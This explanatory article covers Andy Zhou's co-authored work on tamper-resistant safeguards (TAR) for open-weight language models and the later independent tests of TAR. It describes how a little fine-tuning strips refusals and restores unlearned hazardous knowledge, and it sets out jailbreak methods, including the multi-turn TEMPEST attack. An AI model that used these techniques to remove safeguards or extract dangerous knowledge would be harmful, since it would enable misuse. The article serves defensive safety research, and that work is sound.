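# Andy Zhou and the case for open-weight safeguards that survive fine-tuning

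## Who Andy Zhou is and what the argument says

Andy Zhou is a machine-learning researcher who works on the safety and reliability of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. While a student at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, he co-wrote two papers about open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. Developers usually train these models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train that behaviour away, often with very little work. Zhou and his co-authors argued that open-weight models need safeguards that survive such retraining, and they developed a method for building some.

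The first paper, *Toward Robust Unlearning for LLMs*, by Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, appeared in 2024 at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Zhou is the third of its five authors. The second is *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, by Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), which introduced a training method named TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. The team first posted it in August 2024, and ICLR published it the following year. Zhou is fourth of fifteen authors there. (Andy Zou of Carnegie Mellon University and the company Gray Swan AI, whose name comes later in the same list, is a different person.)

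### Zhou's work and his part in the papers

On his website, where the latest news dates from May 2024, Zhou describes himself as a combined bachelor's and master's student and as founder and head of research of Lapis Labs, a student-led research group at Illinois. Ron Arel, another Illinois student, lists himself as the group's former "President & Founder", so the two may well have started it together. Arel told the university that the group began because student interest in machine learning was growing while places in existing labs were getting scarcer (Adams, 2024, *Illinois CS students lead their own research at Lapis Labs*).

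Much of Zhou's own research concerned jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. With Haibo Jin and others, he built GUARD, a system that turns written safety guidelines into role-playing prompts meant to make a model break them. *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2024) describes an algorithm that searches for short strings of text that push a model back toward harmless answers when added to a prompt. Outside his work on safeguards, Zhou led the work on Language Agent Tree Search, a method for making language models more capable by letting them try out several courses of action and compare them before committing to one.

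His later work is connected to Intology, a company that builds systems to automate scientific research. The jobs site Built In lists its founding year as 2025, and Arel describes himself as a co-founder. The evidence for Zhou's connection is a single paper, *TEMPEST*, in which he and Arel described an attack that wears down a model's refusals over many turns of conversation, branching at each turn and following up on replies that partly complied. The company then announced in *zochi publishes a paper* that its research system Zochi had done this work, given only the topic of new jailbreaking methods, and that human researchers remained the authors. This places Zhou among the company's researchers, though his post is unclear. Later in the year, Intology (2025) introduced Locus, a system that beat human experts on a set of AI research tasks. Tempest attacks a model through user messages and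 leaves its weights unchanged, so it is closer to his earlier jailbreak work than to the case for lasting safeguards.

It is safest to treat the argument as the team's, and to say of Zhou only that he co-authored the TAR paper and did part of its experimental work. According to the paper's contribution statement, Zhou ran the experiments on refusal, contributed to the related-work section and helped make the figures. Rishub Tamirisa, Bhrugu Bharathi and Mantas Mazeika led the project. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, advised substantially on the writing and on the framing, which contains most of the argument about open weights. Zhou lists no posts or talks about open weights on his website, and the recorded talk on the paper, also titled *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, is by Mazeika (2024).

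### Weights, and what protects them

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, the weights, and a fairly short program that combines those numbers with some text to predict what comes next. The model in most of the TAR experiments, Meta's Llama 3 8B, has about eight billion weights. Training is the process that sets them. The developer runs a batch of example text through the model, computes a number called the loss that measures how badly the model predicted it, and nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, one step is

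θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss on that batch, ∇L for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η for the size of the nudge. Fine-tuning is the same procedure applied to a finished model with a much smaller dataset. A company might fine-tune a general model on its legal documents, say. Nothing in the formula depends on who runs it or on what the examples teach.

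Developers use fine-tuning to add safeguards. In refusal training, they give the model dangerous requests and reward it for declining them. One common version pairs a refusal with a harmful answer to the same request, then adjusts the weights until the refusal is more likely than the harmful answer. The model still has the knowledge it had before. Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge itself. The developer picks a "forget set" of material the model should lose and a "retain set" of material it should keep, then trains the model until it does no better than guessing on the forget set but scores about as well as before on the retain set. Researchers dispute whether this removes the knowledge or only hides it.

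Companies that keep their weights private have other protections outside the model, because users reach it through the company's servers. The company can block harmful requests and replies with a filter, monitor usage for suspicious patterns, and close the account of anyone who keeps asking about nerve agents. These protections don't work once a user has downloaded the weights, because the company sees no requests and has no account to close. It can publish a filter alongside the model, but the filter is a separate program that the user can choose not to run.

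Users can also remove Zhou's own jailbreak defence, because someone running a downloaded model can leave the protective text off the prompt. The TAR paper, whose related-work section Zhou helped write, lists his method among "system-level defenses", which modify or filter a model's inputs or outputs. Without them, the only safeguards left are those the developer trained into the weights. Tamirisa and colleagues point out that developers of open-weight models have often borrowed even these from models that users reach only through a server. Such safeguards hold up fairly well against clever prompts, but their designers did not have to plan for users who edit the model.

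### The first statement of the case

In their 2024 workshop paper, Tamirisa and colleagues write that alignment methods, or techniques for steering a model's responses toward a desired pattern, "are superficial and can be undone entirely with supervised fine-tuning". Supervised fine-tuning means training a model on example prompts paired with the desired answers. They note that ordinary open-source software has long-established ways of dealing with malicious use, whereas large neural networks are hard to interpret and even harder to intervene on.

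A safeguard is superficial, in this argument, if it changes only which answers a model tends to give. The model can still give the other answers, and a little training in the opposite direction brings them back. The proposed remedy was to corrupt the model's internal representations of the unwanted concepts, so that an attacker who can see and retrain every weight still cannot recover them. In tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 ordinary subjects, the reported accuracy fell to chance on the concepts chosen for forgetting and held on the rest.

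The claim that fine-tuning cannot recover the lost performance is stronger than the one the team later defended, because it covers every possible fine-tuning run, including very long ones. MMLU also contains mostly harmless academic material, so success there shows that a developer can target chosen concepts, but not whether the approach works on dangerous ones. In the TAR paper, the team switched to questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge, set an explicit limit on how much compute the attacker could use, and accepted that their method somewhat reduces the model's general ability.

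### The argument in five premises

The authors nowhere number their premises. Put together from the two papers, the argument runs as follows.

1. People could put capable open-weight models to serious misuse. (Empirical, though how much risk is too much is a question of policy.)
2. Whoever holds the weights can change them. (Empirical, and very nearly true by definition.)
3. Existing safeguards come off after a few training steps. (Empirical.)
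4. Nobody can recall a release. (Empirical.)
5. Developers can build safeguards that resist an attacker of limited means. (Empirical.)

Therefore, developers need such safeguards if they are to release capable open-weight models safely. (Policy.)

The papers do least to support the claim about misuse. Tamirisa and colleagues note that the best open-weight models of 2024 had come to rival closed ones and that "many have raised concerns" about malicious use. Mazeika said in his talk that putting a model on the internet gives it to everyone, "including terrorist groups and death cults". The team's experiments measure how well a model answers multiple-choice questions on expert topics adjacent to the dangerous ones, and how often it goes along with harmful requests. They do not measure how much the model would add to what somebody bent on harm could do without it. Both papers therefore offer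 little evidence against the view that language models add little to what a determined group can already do.

Anyone who holds an open-weight model can change its weights, which is part of what makes it open-weight, and attackers have a lot of freedom in how they do it. They choose the training data, the size of each update, the number of examples per step and the number of steps. They can retrain every weight or, with less computation, train a small set of additional ones. They can also train the model on harmless text first and then on dangerous text, a sequence that broke an early version of TAR. The developer has to publish one set of weights, after which attackers can experiment in private for as long as they like, on as many copies as they like, and need to succeed only once.

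Attackers don't have unlimited money and hardware. The TAR paper assumes an attacker won't spend a significant fraction of the computing power used in the original training, because anyone with that much could train their own model without safeguards. This makes sense as an upper limit, but most of the team's test attacks were far below it. They ran for 500 steps, and the original training of a model like Llama 3 takes many thousands of times more computation than that. An attacker could go far past 500 steps and still use only a small fraction of the computation needed to train a model from scratch.

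The freedom to change weights is also the main reason people want open weights. The authors call the ability to fine-tune on one's own data "an important property" of open-weight models and say that a good safeguard should preserve it. This rules out locking the weights so that no training works. The developer wants a model that users can still teach economics or French, but that no affordable training run can teach the dangerous material.

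The paper therefore defines a safeguard as tamper-resistant if the model's safety score stays high after a broad range of strong attacks within the stated computing limit. It adds a second score for general ability, because a developer could get perfect resistance by overwriting the weights with random noise, which would make the model useless. The definition covers only changes to weights, so a model could meet it and still be vulnerable to jailbreak prompts.

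Mazeika gave Llama 2, an earlier Meta model, as an example of how easily existing safeguards can be removed. Its refusals held up well against hostile prompts, but a couple of steps of fine-tuning removed them, and he recalled that somebody had done this within a week of the release. The TAR paper makes the same claim about unlearning. This premise is the easiest of the five to test, since anyone with the weights and modest hardware can check it.

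The other facts are serious because released weights can't be recalled. A company can quickly patch a vulnerability in a model it hosts, but copies of the weights that people have already downloaded will still have it. Tamper-resistant safeguards have the same problem. The developer can't update them in those copies, so they have to withstand attacks that nobody had thought of at release. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge this in their discussion of limitations, writing that tamper-resistance increases the initial effort an adversary needs but "can eventually be circumvented".

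So the claim that developers can build such safeguards has to be fairly modest, and it depends on what "limited means" covers. In their abstract, the authors say that adversaries cannot remove their safeguards "even after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning". When they summarize their main experiments, they say more cautiously that strong tamper-resistance "may be possible". The safeguards are worth having if resisting hundreds of steps keeps out most of the people who would misuse a model, but they are worth much less if the most worrying of those people would be willing to run ten thousand.

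Even if all five premises are true, they do not quite establish the conclusion. If misuse can be serious, weights can be changed, safeguards are weak and released models cannot be recalled, there is at least as good a case for never releasing the weights. The case for better safeguards depends on a further belief that open release is worth preserving, which the team holds. Mazeika said that open-weight models reduce concentration of power, spread the benefits of AI and speed up academic research, including research on AI safety. This is a policy judgement, and the argument depends on it as much as on any of the experiments. Someone could accept every technical claim in both papers and still think that the benefits are too small to justify releasing dangerous models, or that the dangers are too remote to justify making useful models worse.

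The conclusion is also that tamper-resistance is necessary for safe release, not that it is sufficient. The authors describe it as a supplement to broader efforts against malicious use. Neither paper calls for a ban on open weights. Both propose a line of research, which the TAR authors consider crucial for continuing to deploy open-weight models. The TAR authors also put their code and models online for anyone to download.

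## Why refusal training comes undone, and an attempt to make it last

Of the five premises, the claim that a few training steps remove existing safeguards has the strongest evidence, some of it older than TAR. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two leading chat models of the time, Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, on small sets of harmful examples. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests, covering 11 kinds of use that the two companies prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade the answers. Fine-tuning on ten examples, for less than $0.20, made GPT-3.5 Turbo answer nearly any harmful request. Llama 2 also lost most of its safeguards.

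Developers use thousands or even millions of examples to train refusals into a model, yet fine-tuning on ten can remove them. This fits the view that refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, since a model could not learn from ten examples how to answer hundreds of unrelated requests.

Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident. This happened, though to a lesser extent, when Qi and colleagues trained the same models on popular, harmless datasets. They give the example of somebody who turns a model into a tutor for high-school students, trusts the original safety training, and never checks whether it still works.

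Some of the same researchers explained the problem more precisely in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each one using probabilities that depend on all the text so far. The researchers found that safety training changes these probabilities mainly for the first few tokens. A safety-trained model is very likely to begin its reply to a dangerous request with something like "I can't help with that", and the rest of the refusal follows from that opening. If fine-tuning changes the opening, the model chooses the remaining tokens using probabilities that safety training barely changed.

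They also tried two remedies. Extending safety training beyond the opening tokens often made models more robust against common exploits. Limiting how far fine-tuning can shift the opening tokens made refusals last longer. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could adopt the second remedy now, but nobody can make someone who has downloaded a model use it.

The diagnosis has held up in later papers. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) takes it as established and examines why training leaves the later tokens so close to the original model. *ShallowDefend* (2026), a paper on a newer defence, still describes the safety training of current models as "known to be shallow".

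### Protection in the prompt

A company that runs the model itself can work around shallow refusals, because it controls part of what the model reads. In *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, Zhou and his co-authors did this with a protective string of only 20 tokens. On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, they tested it against an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a prompt until another complies. The attack worked on GPT-4 half the time without the string and 6% of the time with it. The gains were smaller on HarmBench, a broader test with several attacks that the researchers had not used when searching for the string. The average attack success rate against GPT-4 fell from 19.2% to 15.7% on that test.

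The string seems to work by strengthening a model's existing tendency to refuse, as the researchers concluded. They suggested that this was why it gave Vicuna, an older model without much safety training, little protection against hand-written jailbreaks, which succeeded 79% of the time without the string and 70% with it. The string did help Vicuna against the rewriting attack, cutting the success rate from 82% to 16%. None of this helps with open weights, because the user can leave the string out.

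The algorithm's basic structure does carry over to TAR, though. The algorithm alternates between finding the jailbreak that works best against the current string and changing the string to stop it. TAR also alternates between attack and defense, but its attacker fine-tunes the model and its defender changes the model's weights.

### What counts as tamper-resistant

Tamirisa and colleagues define tamper-resistance through a contest with two moves. The developer releases a model with weights θ_G, where G stands for the safeguard, and the attacker fine-tunes them into θ′_G within a compute limit, such as 500 steps. The safety score has to be high for both sets of weights, but the capability score only has to be high for θ_G, because keeping the attacked model useful is up to the attacker.

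For refusals, the safety score is the share of HarmBench's jailbreak prompts that fail to get a harmful answer. The capability score comes from MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations out of ten.

The definition does not specify how high is high enough or how broad the range of attacks must be, so tamper-resistance is a matter of degree, and a safeguard can be called tamper-resistant only relative to the attacks tried on it. The authors understood this and added some of their test attacks because those attacks had broken earlier versions of TAR. But the attacker in their contest only fine-tunes, while a real attacker can use any method that access to the weights allows.

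### How TAR works

TAR builds the attack into the training. In outline, the developer does the following.

1. Start with a model that has an ordinary safeguard. For the refusal experiment this was Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained to refuse.
2. Simulate an attacker by fine-tuning the model on harmful answers for 64 steps.
3. Measure how safe the attacked model is, using examples that the simulated attacker did not train on.
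4. Calculate how to change the original weights, from before the attack, so that the attacked model would have come out safer.
5. Calculate a second change that preserves the original model's ordinary abilities.
6. Apply both changes to the original weights, throw the attacked version away, and repeat.

For refusals the team went round this loop 100 times. The objective they were minimizing is

min_θ  λ_TR · E[ L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain)

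Here θ is the set of weights that the developer will release, and min_θ means searching for the θ that makes the whole expression as small as possible. The term attack(θ) is those weights after a simulated attack, and E is an average over attacks drawn from a training set, A_train. The tamper-resistance loss, L_TR, is large when the attacked model behaves unsafely on the examples in D_TR. The retain loss, L_retain, is large when the model has become worse at the harmless material in D_retain. The multipliers λ_TR and λ_retain set how much each loss counts, and in the refusal experiment they were 0.1 and 1.

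Unlike the loss in ordinary safety training, L_TR depends on attack(θ) rather than θ, so TAR trains the weights to behave well even after 64 steps of an attack, not just now. The method borrows from meta-learning, a family of techniques usually used to find a starting point from which a model can learn new tasks quickly, but applies it to find one from which a particular kind of learning goes badly.

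The fourth step is the hard one. To know exactly how a change in the original weights would affect the model after the attack, the developer would have to trace the effect through all 64 updates for eight billion weights. TAR instead approximates the attack as a fixed shift, so that attack(θ) is θ plus some displacement. The developer calculates which direction would make the attacked model safer and moves the original weights in that direction. This reduces the computation enough to make the method practical. The team saved more computation by measuring safety at many points along each simulated attack, so that each one also served as a series of shorter attacks. Even so, training took eight high-end Nvidia processors, and the paper lists the computation needed to scale up to larger models among TAR's limitations.

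The retain loss has two parts:

L_retain(θ; D_retain) = E[ L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_θ₀(x)‖² ]

E is now an average over harmless texts x, and L_LM is the usual language-modelling loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the text. The second part penalizes the squared distance between h_θ(x), the model's internal activity while processing x, and the same activity in the model the loop started from, whose weights are θ₀. With these two parts, the developer tries to keep the model's performance on harmless text, and its internal processing of that text, much as they were before.

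For the tamper-resistance loss, the team used different formulas for the two kinds of safeguard. To withhold hazardous knowledge they used one based on entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. For refusals they used direct preference optimization, or DPO, a common way of training a model on pairs of better and worse answers. For a request x with a refusal r and a harmful answer h, the standard DPO loss is

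L_DPO(θ) = −log σ( β · [ log( π_θ(r|x) / π_ref(r|x) ) − log( π_θ(h|x) / π_ref(h|x) ) ] )

Here π_θ(r|x) is the probability that the model gives the refusal, and π_ref(r|x) is the same probability under a fixed reference model, which is the model as it was before TAR. The first logarithm inside the brackets measures how much more likely the refusal has become, and the second measures the same for the harmful answer. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant that controls how strongly the loss reacts to these changes. If neither answer has become more or less likely, the loss is about 0.69. It falls toward zero as the refusal becomes more likely relative to the harmful answer, and rises if the reverse happens.

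TAR applies this loss to the attacked model, replacing θ with attack(θ). The simulated attacker first trains the model for up to 64 steps to make harmful answers more likely, so the loss is small only if the model still favors refusals over harmful answers afterward.

### The refusal experiment

Zhou's experiments were in this part of the work. The team attacked the finished model with five fine-tuning runs and compared it with the original Llama 3 8B Instruct and three models that other researchers had trained to resist misuse. The results below are from Tamirisa and colleagues, and each figure for attacks after tampering is an average over the five runs.

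| Model | Attack success after tampering | Attack success before tampering | MT-Bench score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 63.9% | 31.4% | 6.3 |
| Ordinary refusal training | 72.5% | 14.7% | 8.1 |
| RepNoise | 74.5% | 18.8% | 6.2 |
| R2D2 | 78.3% | 25.0% | 6.0 |
| Representation Rerouting | 84.8% | 1.4% | 8.0 |

TAR held up best after tampering, but not by much. After fine-tuning, the model still gave harmful answers to nearly two-thirds of the test prompts, a rate only 8.6 percentage points lower than that of the model with no special protection. For practical purposes, whoever fine-tuned it has removed the safeguard, because they can reword a request the model refuses or train it a little longer.

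TAR also made the model considerably worse at conversation. Its MT-Bench score fell from 8.1 to 6.3, even after the team gave it another 100 steps of ordinary training to improve this ability. As the team points out, 6.3 is still better than some fairly capable open-weight models manage, but a developer deciding whether to use TAR would compare the result with the model they already had.

A second drawback gets less attention in the paper. Before any tampering, jailbreak prompts worked on the TAR model 31.4% of the time, more than twice as often as on the ordinary model. The authors say that this was not their priority, and they suggest combining TAR with a defence such as Representation Rerouting, which disrupts the internal activity that harmful prompts produce. As tested, TAR made misuse somewhat harder for people willing to retrain the weights but easier for everyone else. That would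 matter a good deal in a real release, because typing a jailbreak is much less trouble than fine-tuning a model.

Representation Rerouting was by far the best defence in the table against prompts and the worst after fine-tuning, so a developer can learn very little about how well a safeguard will survive fine-tuning by testing it with prompts alone. The comparisons with R2D2 and RepNoise are less useful because their developers started from different, older models.

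TAR looked much better during training than it did in the test. By the end of the 100 rounds, refusals scored higher than harmful answers in nearly every comparison throughout the simulated attacks. There are two likely reasons for the difference. The test attacks used a different set of harmful examples from the one the defence had trained against. And the DPO loss only compares a refusal with one particular harmful answer, while a model asked for something dangerous can write many others.

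All five test attacks used the same dataset and differed only in a few training settings, so they are hardly the broad range that the definition requires. The paper's main claim, that adversaries cannot remove the safeguards even after hundreds of fine-tuning steps, must therefore rest on the experiments with hazardous knowledge, where the team ran up to 26 attacks and got much stronger results. The refusal experiment shows that training against simulated attacks can make some difference, but it is far from showing that developers can build refusals that last.

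### What later tests found

Two years after the team first posted its paper, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test. In *TAMPERBENCH*, they put 21 open-weight models through nine kinds of tampering, from harmless fine-tuning to methods designed to strip out refusals. For nearly every pairing of model and method, they ran 40 trials with different settings, as a determined attacker might, and kept the most harmful result. They discarded any trial in which the model lost more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. This matters because some attacks leave a model that agrees to every request but is no longer capable enough to carry out many of them.

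They scored each answer from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. The worst-case score was above 0.74 for all 21 models, including five that other researchers had hardened. Most of the models had eight billion weights or fewer, but results were no better in smaller trials on models with 32 and 70 billion.

One of the hardened models was a TAR model that Zhou's team had released. Its worst case was about 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the same Llama model without TAR. Hossain and colleagues also counted refusals. After malicious tampering, the TAR model still refused 38% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model and roughly the same for models hardened with the other four defences.

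But the TAR model was also much less capable before anyone tampered with it. It scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of the gap arose because the model often failed to give its answer as a letter, but a more forgiving grader raised its score only to 24%, on a test where guessing would get about 10%. The model may therefore seem safer partly because it is worse at everything, including harmful tasks. It is also unclear which TAR model the researchers tested. They compare its loss of ability with a figure from the biosecurity experiments, so it may have been a model trained to withhold knowledge rather than the one trained to refuse.

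They removed some of this doubt by training TAR models themselves with the original code. When they repeated the five attacks from the refusal experiment, TAR lowered the average harmfulness score from 0.760 to 0.717, a small improvement in the same direction as Zhou's team had reported. Under the full set of malicious attacks, TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama 3 8B Instruct and had no effect on two other models. A simplified version did better against a deliberately weakened attack, lowering the score from 0.39 to 0.22. Such defences may therefore have some use against careless or half-hearted tampering, even if they do little against a serious attempt.

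The most favourable independent result is from Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. They trained their own TAR version of Llama 3.1 8B, using shorter simulated attacks than the original team used, and compared it with four other defences. Fine-tuning attacks succeeded 76.6% of the time on the undefended model and 50.4% of the time on the TAR model, the lowest rate among the five defences. The TAR model was again less capable, scoring 47.4% on MMLU against 68.0% for the original model.

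Kuo and colleagues also found that TAR-trained refusals weaken under methods that involve no fine-tuning. They trace this to the same weakness Qi's team exposed three years earlier: the harmful knowledge is still in the model, and a defence that only stops the model from using it has to withstand every method of extracting it.

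## Whether hazardous knowledge can be removed for good

If a safeguard fails because the harmful knowledge is still in the model, the obvious remedy is to remove that knowledge. This is the more ambitious half of the claim that developers can build safeguards against attackers with limited resources.

Developers can keep a model from sharing knowledge in several ways that look alike from the outside. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in place. Other methods go further and hide it, so the model fails ordinary tests on the subject, but its weights still hold enough that a little training brings the answers back. If the developer has removed the knowledge, or kept the relevant text out of the training data so that the model never learned it, an attacker has to teach the model the subject from scratch.

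A model's answers may not reveal whether knowledge is gone or only hidden, as Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until the two gave practically the same outputs in both languages. Judging by its outputs, the bilingual model had forgotten Korean. But when the researchers fine-tuned both models on Korean text, the originally bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the English-only one. To test whether knowledge is gone, researchers have to try to restore it and measure how much work that takes.

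### What WMDP measures

The TAR team measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). Several members of the TAR team also worked on WMDP, though Zhou did not. The benchmark consists of four-option multiple-choice questions, which specialists wrote at a cost of more than $200,000. The first version had 4,157 questions, and the TAR team used a version with 3,668. According to *ICCU* (2026), a paper on a newer unlearning method, 1,273 of these are about biology, 1,987 about cybersecurity and 408 about chemistry.

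The questions cover knowledge that leads up to dangerous information, is closely related to it or forms part of it, such as laboratory techniques for reconstructing viruses. They do not ask for the dangerous information directly, because publishing questions on how to make smallpox, for example, would help people make it. The hope is that a model without the knowledge tested will lack the dangerous knowledge too. Li and colleagues had some evidence for this. Two models scored about the same on the public biology questions as on 122 withheld as too sensitive to publish, both before and after unlearning.

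A high score does not show that a model could help somebody build a weapon, which takes a long series of steps and the ability to put them together. A low score is more informative, but it is hard to say what a model without the knowledge would score. Guessing at random gets 25%, yet O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest answer gets 46% on the biology questions. So if an attacked model climbs to 40%, the attacker may have restored some skill at multiple-choice tests but little knowledge of virology.

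### Why TAR maximizes uncertainty

For refusals, the TAR team could reward the attacked model for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer. Removing knowledge required a different target, and the natural choice was the attacker's own loss, −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the model gives to the correct next token y. An earlier method for smaller language models tried to make this loss as large as possible.

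Tamirisa and colleagues found that maximizing the attacker's loss did not work well. The loss rose sharply in the first few steps of each simulated attack, then came down and stayed low, so a real attacker would only have had to keep fine-tuning. Because the loss, −log p(y), has no upper limit, training to maximize it can also diverge.

They maximized entropy instead:

H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that the attacked model gives to the i-th token in its vocabulary. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token. It reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the vocabulary size, when every token is equally likely. Training minimizes loss, so the tamper-resistance loss is the average entropy with a minus sign:

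L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR) = −E[ H( p_attack(θ)(·|x) ) ]

The average is over hazardous texts x. The attacker is trying to raise the probability of the correct next token, which is low when the model spreads its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary. With this loss, the model's uncertainty eventually rose to its maximum at every step of the simulated attacks, not just the early ones.

The team first trained the model with a safeguard that pushed its internal activity on hazardous text toward fixed random values, then ran TAR's loop of attack and repair 750 times. The protection lasted longer than the 64-step attacks used in training. In one 1,000-step attack on the biology model, entropy stayed close to its maximum for about the first 200 steps, and the attacker's loss never fell below 7. The same attack broke LLMU, an older unlearning method, in under 20 steps.

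### The results, and what an average hides

The team ran 26 fine-tuning attacks on the biology model and 24 on each of the other two. The table shows accuracy on the matching WMDP questions. It also includes results for RMU, an unlearning method from the WMDP project that scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous text.

| Subject | Undefended | TAR before attack | TAR after attack (average) | TAR after worst attack | RMU after attack (average) |
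|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 68% | 64.9% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 38% | 46.0% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 36% | 42.2% |

In biology, the undefended model scores 45.5 points above the guessing level of 25%. After an average attack, the TAR model scores 10.2 points above guessing, so attackers recover about 22% of the undefended model's margin (10.2/45.5). Against RMU, they recover about 88% (39.9/45.5). This weakness was expected, since Li and colleagues had designed RMU mainly for models that run on a company's servers and acknowledged that it does not stop an open model from relearning the material.

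The most effective attack on TAR raised accuracy to 68%, 43 points above guessing, recovering about 95% of the accuracy TAR had removed. For security, this result matters more than the average across attacks because an attacker needs only one success.

The average does not describe any of the attacks very well. Eighteen of the 26 left the biology model's accuracy at 30% or below, and the other eight raised it to 43% or higher. TAR mostly either held almost completely or failed badly, so the average depends on how many attacks of each kind the team happened to include. The worst attacks in chemistry and cybersecurity look milder, but TAR had less accuracy to remove there. Those attacks still recovered 57% and 51% of the removed accuracy, respectively.

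Developers can patch some of these failures before release. One kind of attack had broken an earlier version of TAR. When the team added it to TAR's training, accuracy after that kind of attack fell from 58.7% to 29.7%, and the average across all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%.

### What the safeguard costs

TAR lowered accuracy on the MMLU subjects the model was supposed to keep by 10.6 points, averaged across the three models. In the worst case, biology, accuracy fell from 67.3% to 54.7%, while RMU lowered it by only 1.5 points. A developer would therefore give up a good deal of general ability for TAR's extra resistance.

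The team also tested whether people could still fine-tune the models for harmless purposes, using economics as the example. Accuracy on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7% for the biology model and from 58.6% to 62.8% for the chemistry model, while scores on the hazardous questions barely changed. This is a good sign, but economics is far from virology, and a hospital or vaccine laboratory would want to train the model on a subject much closer to it.

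Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that where TAR keeps the score on hazardous knowledge low after an attack, the model's general ability is also low. That is fine if the person fine-tuning the model is an attacker, but a legitimate user whose data happens to include some restricted material could end up with a poor model for no obvious reason.

### The re-evaluation and the authors' reply

Researchers at Princeton and Google then tested the biology model in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025). They ran three of the TAR team's own attacks five times each, using different random seeds to change the order of the training examples. The TAR team's reported results fell within the range they found. But the best run of each attack raised accuracy above 60%, so an attacker who fails the first time can try the same attack again.

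Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on the retain set, the text the TAR team had chosen as material to keep. This should have taught the model nothing about the restricted subject, yet its score on the hazardous biology questions largely recovered. They argue that if training on unrelated data brings knowledge back, it was never removed. The argument depends on how cleanly the TAR team had separated the retain set from the hazardous text, since both were about biology. Still, the same thing happened with RepNoise, one of the defences in the refusal experiment, where training on 100 harmless examples largely restored the model's ability to answer harmful questions.

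The Princeton and Google team also found that in the attacks TAR withstood, the first few updates were far too large and seemed to wreck the model. This is a likely reason those attacks failed, and it would explain why general ability collapses along with hazardous knowledge. Wrecking the model does obstruct an attacker, but it does not remove the knowledge while leaving the model working.

An earlier release of the TAR model had a simpler flaw. It scored about 25% on the standard test, but over 45% when the researchers put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers. The TAR team traced this to the data used to preserve the model's general ability, which contained a significant amount of the material the model was supposed to lose. They cleaned the data and trained new models. Qi and colleagues confirmed that the flaw was gone, though they found the new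 biology model overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

The TAR team also found that a software library had been overriding their random seeds, so their tests had used only data orderings that had already come up in TAR's training. After they corrected this, results at 1,000 steps varied between seeds, as the Princeton and Google team had said. At 500 steps, robustness held across seeds for nearly all the attacks.

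Tamirisa and colleagues narrowed their claims accordingly. In August 2024, they reported resistance to 28 attacks and to fine-tuning of up to 5,000 steps. The 2025 version has 26 attacks and claims resistance to "hundreds of steps" of fine-tuning, and the biology model's average score after attack is 35.2%, up from 31.3%. The two teams disagree less than they seem to, since the repeated attacks ran for 1,000 steps and the revised claim is about 500. The revised paper includes the attack that reached 68%, so even the narrower claim has exceptions.

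Qi and colleagues suggest treating such safeguards more like household safes. One standard rating certifies that a safe will withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, not that it is impossible to open. TAR could receive a similar rating for stated kinds of fine-tuning and a stated number of steps, but it has not been shown to remove knowledge.

### Keeping the knowledge out from the start

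O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, avoided the need to remove hazardous knowledge from a model by filtering it out of the training data. They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. A program searched every document for terms drawn from hazardous biology papers. For the strictest version, the team removed every flagged document, about 8% of those in the main phase of training. For a milder version, they ran the flagged documents from the final phase through a small classifier and put back the ones it rated harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

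The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on some 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, more than ten times what the other defences tested could withstand. The researchers left TAR out of the comparison because it was expensive and delicate to train, and because earlier tests had found it weak against fine-tuning and damaging to general ability.

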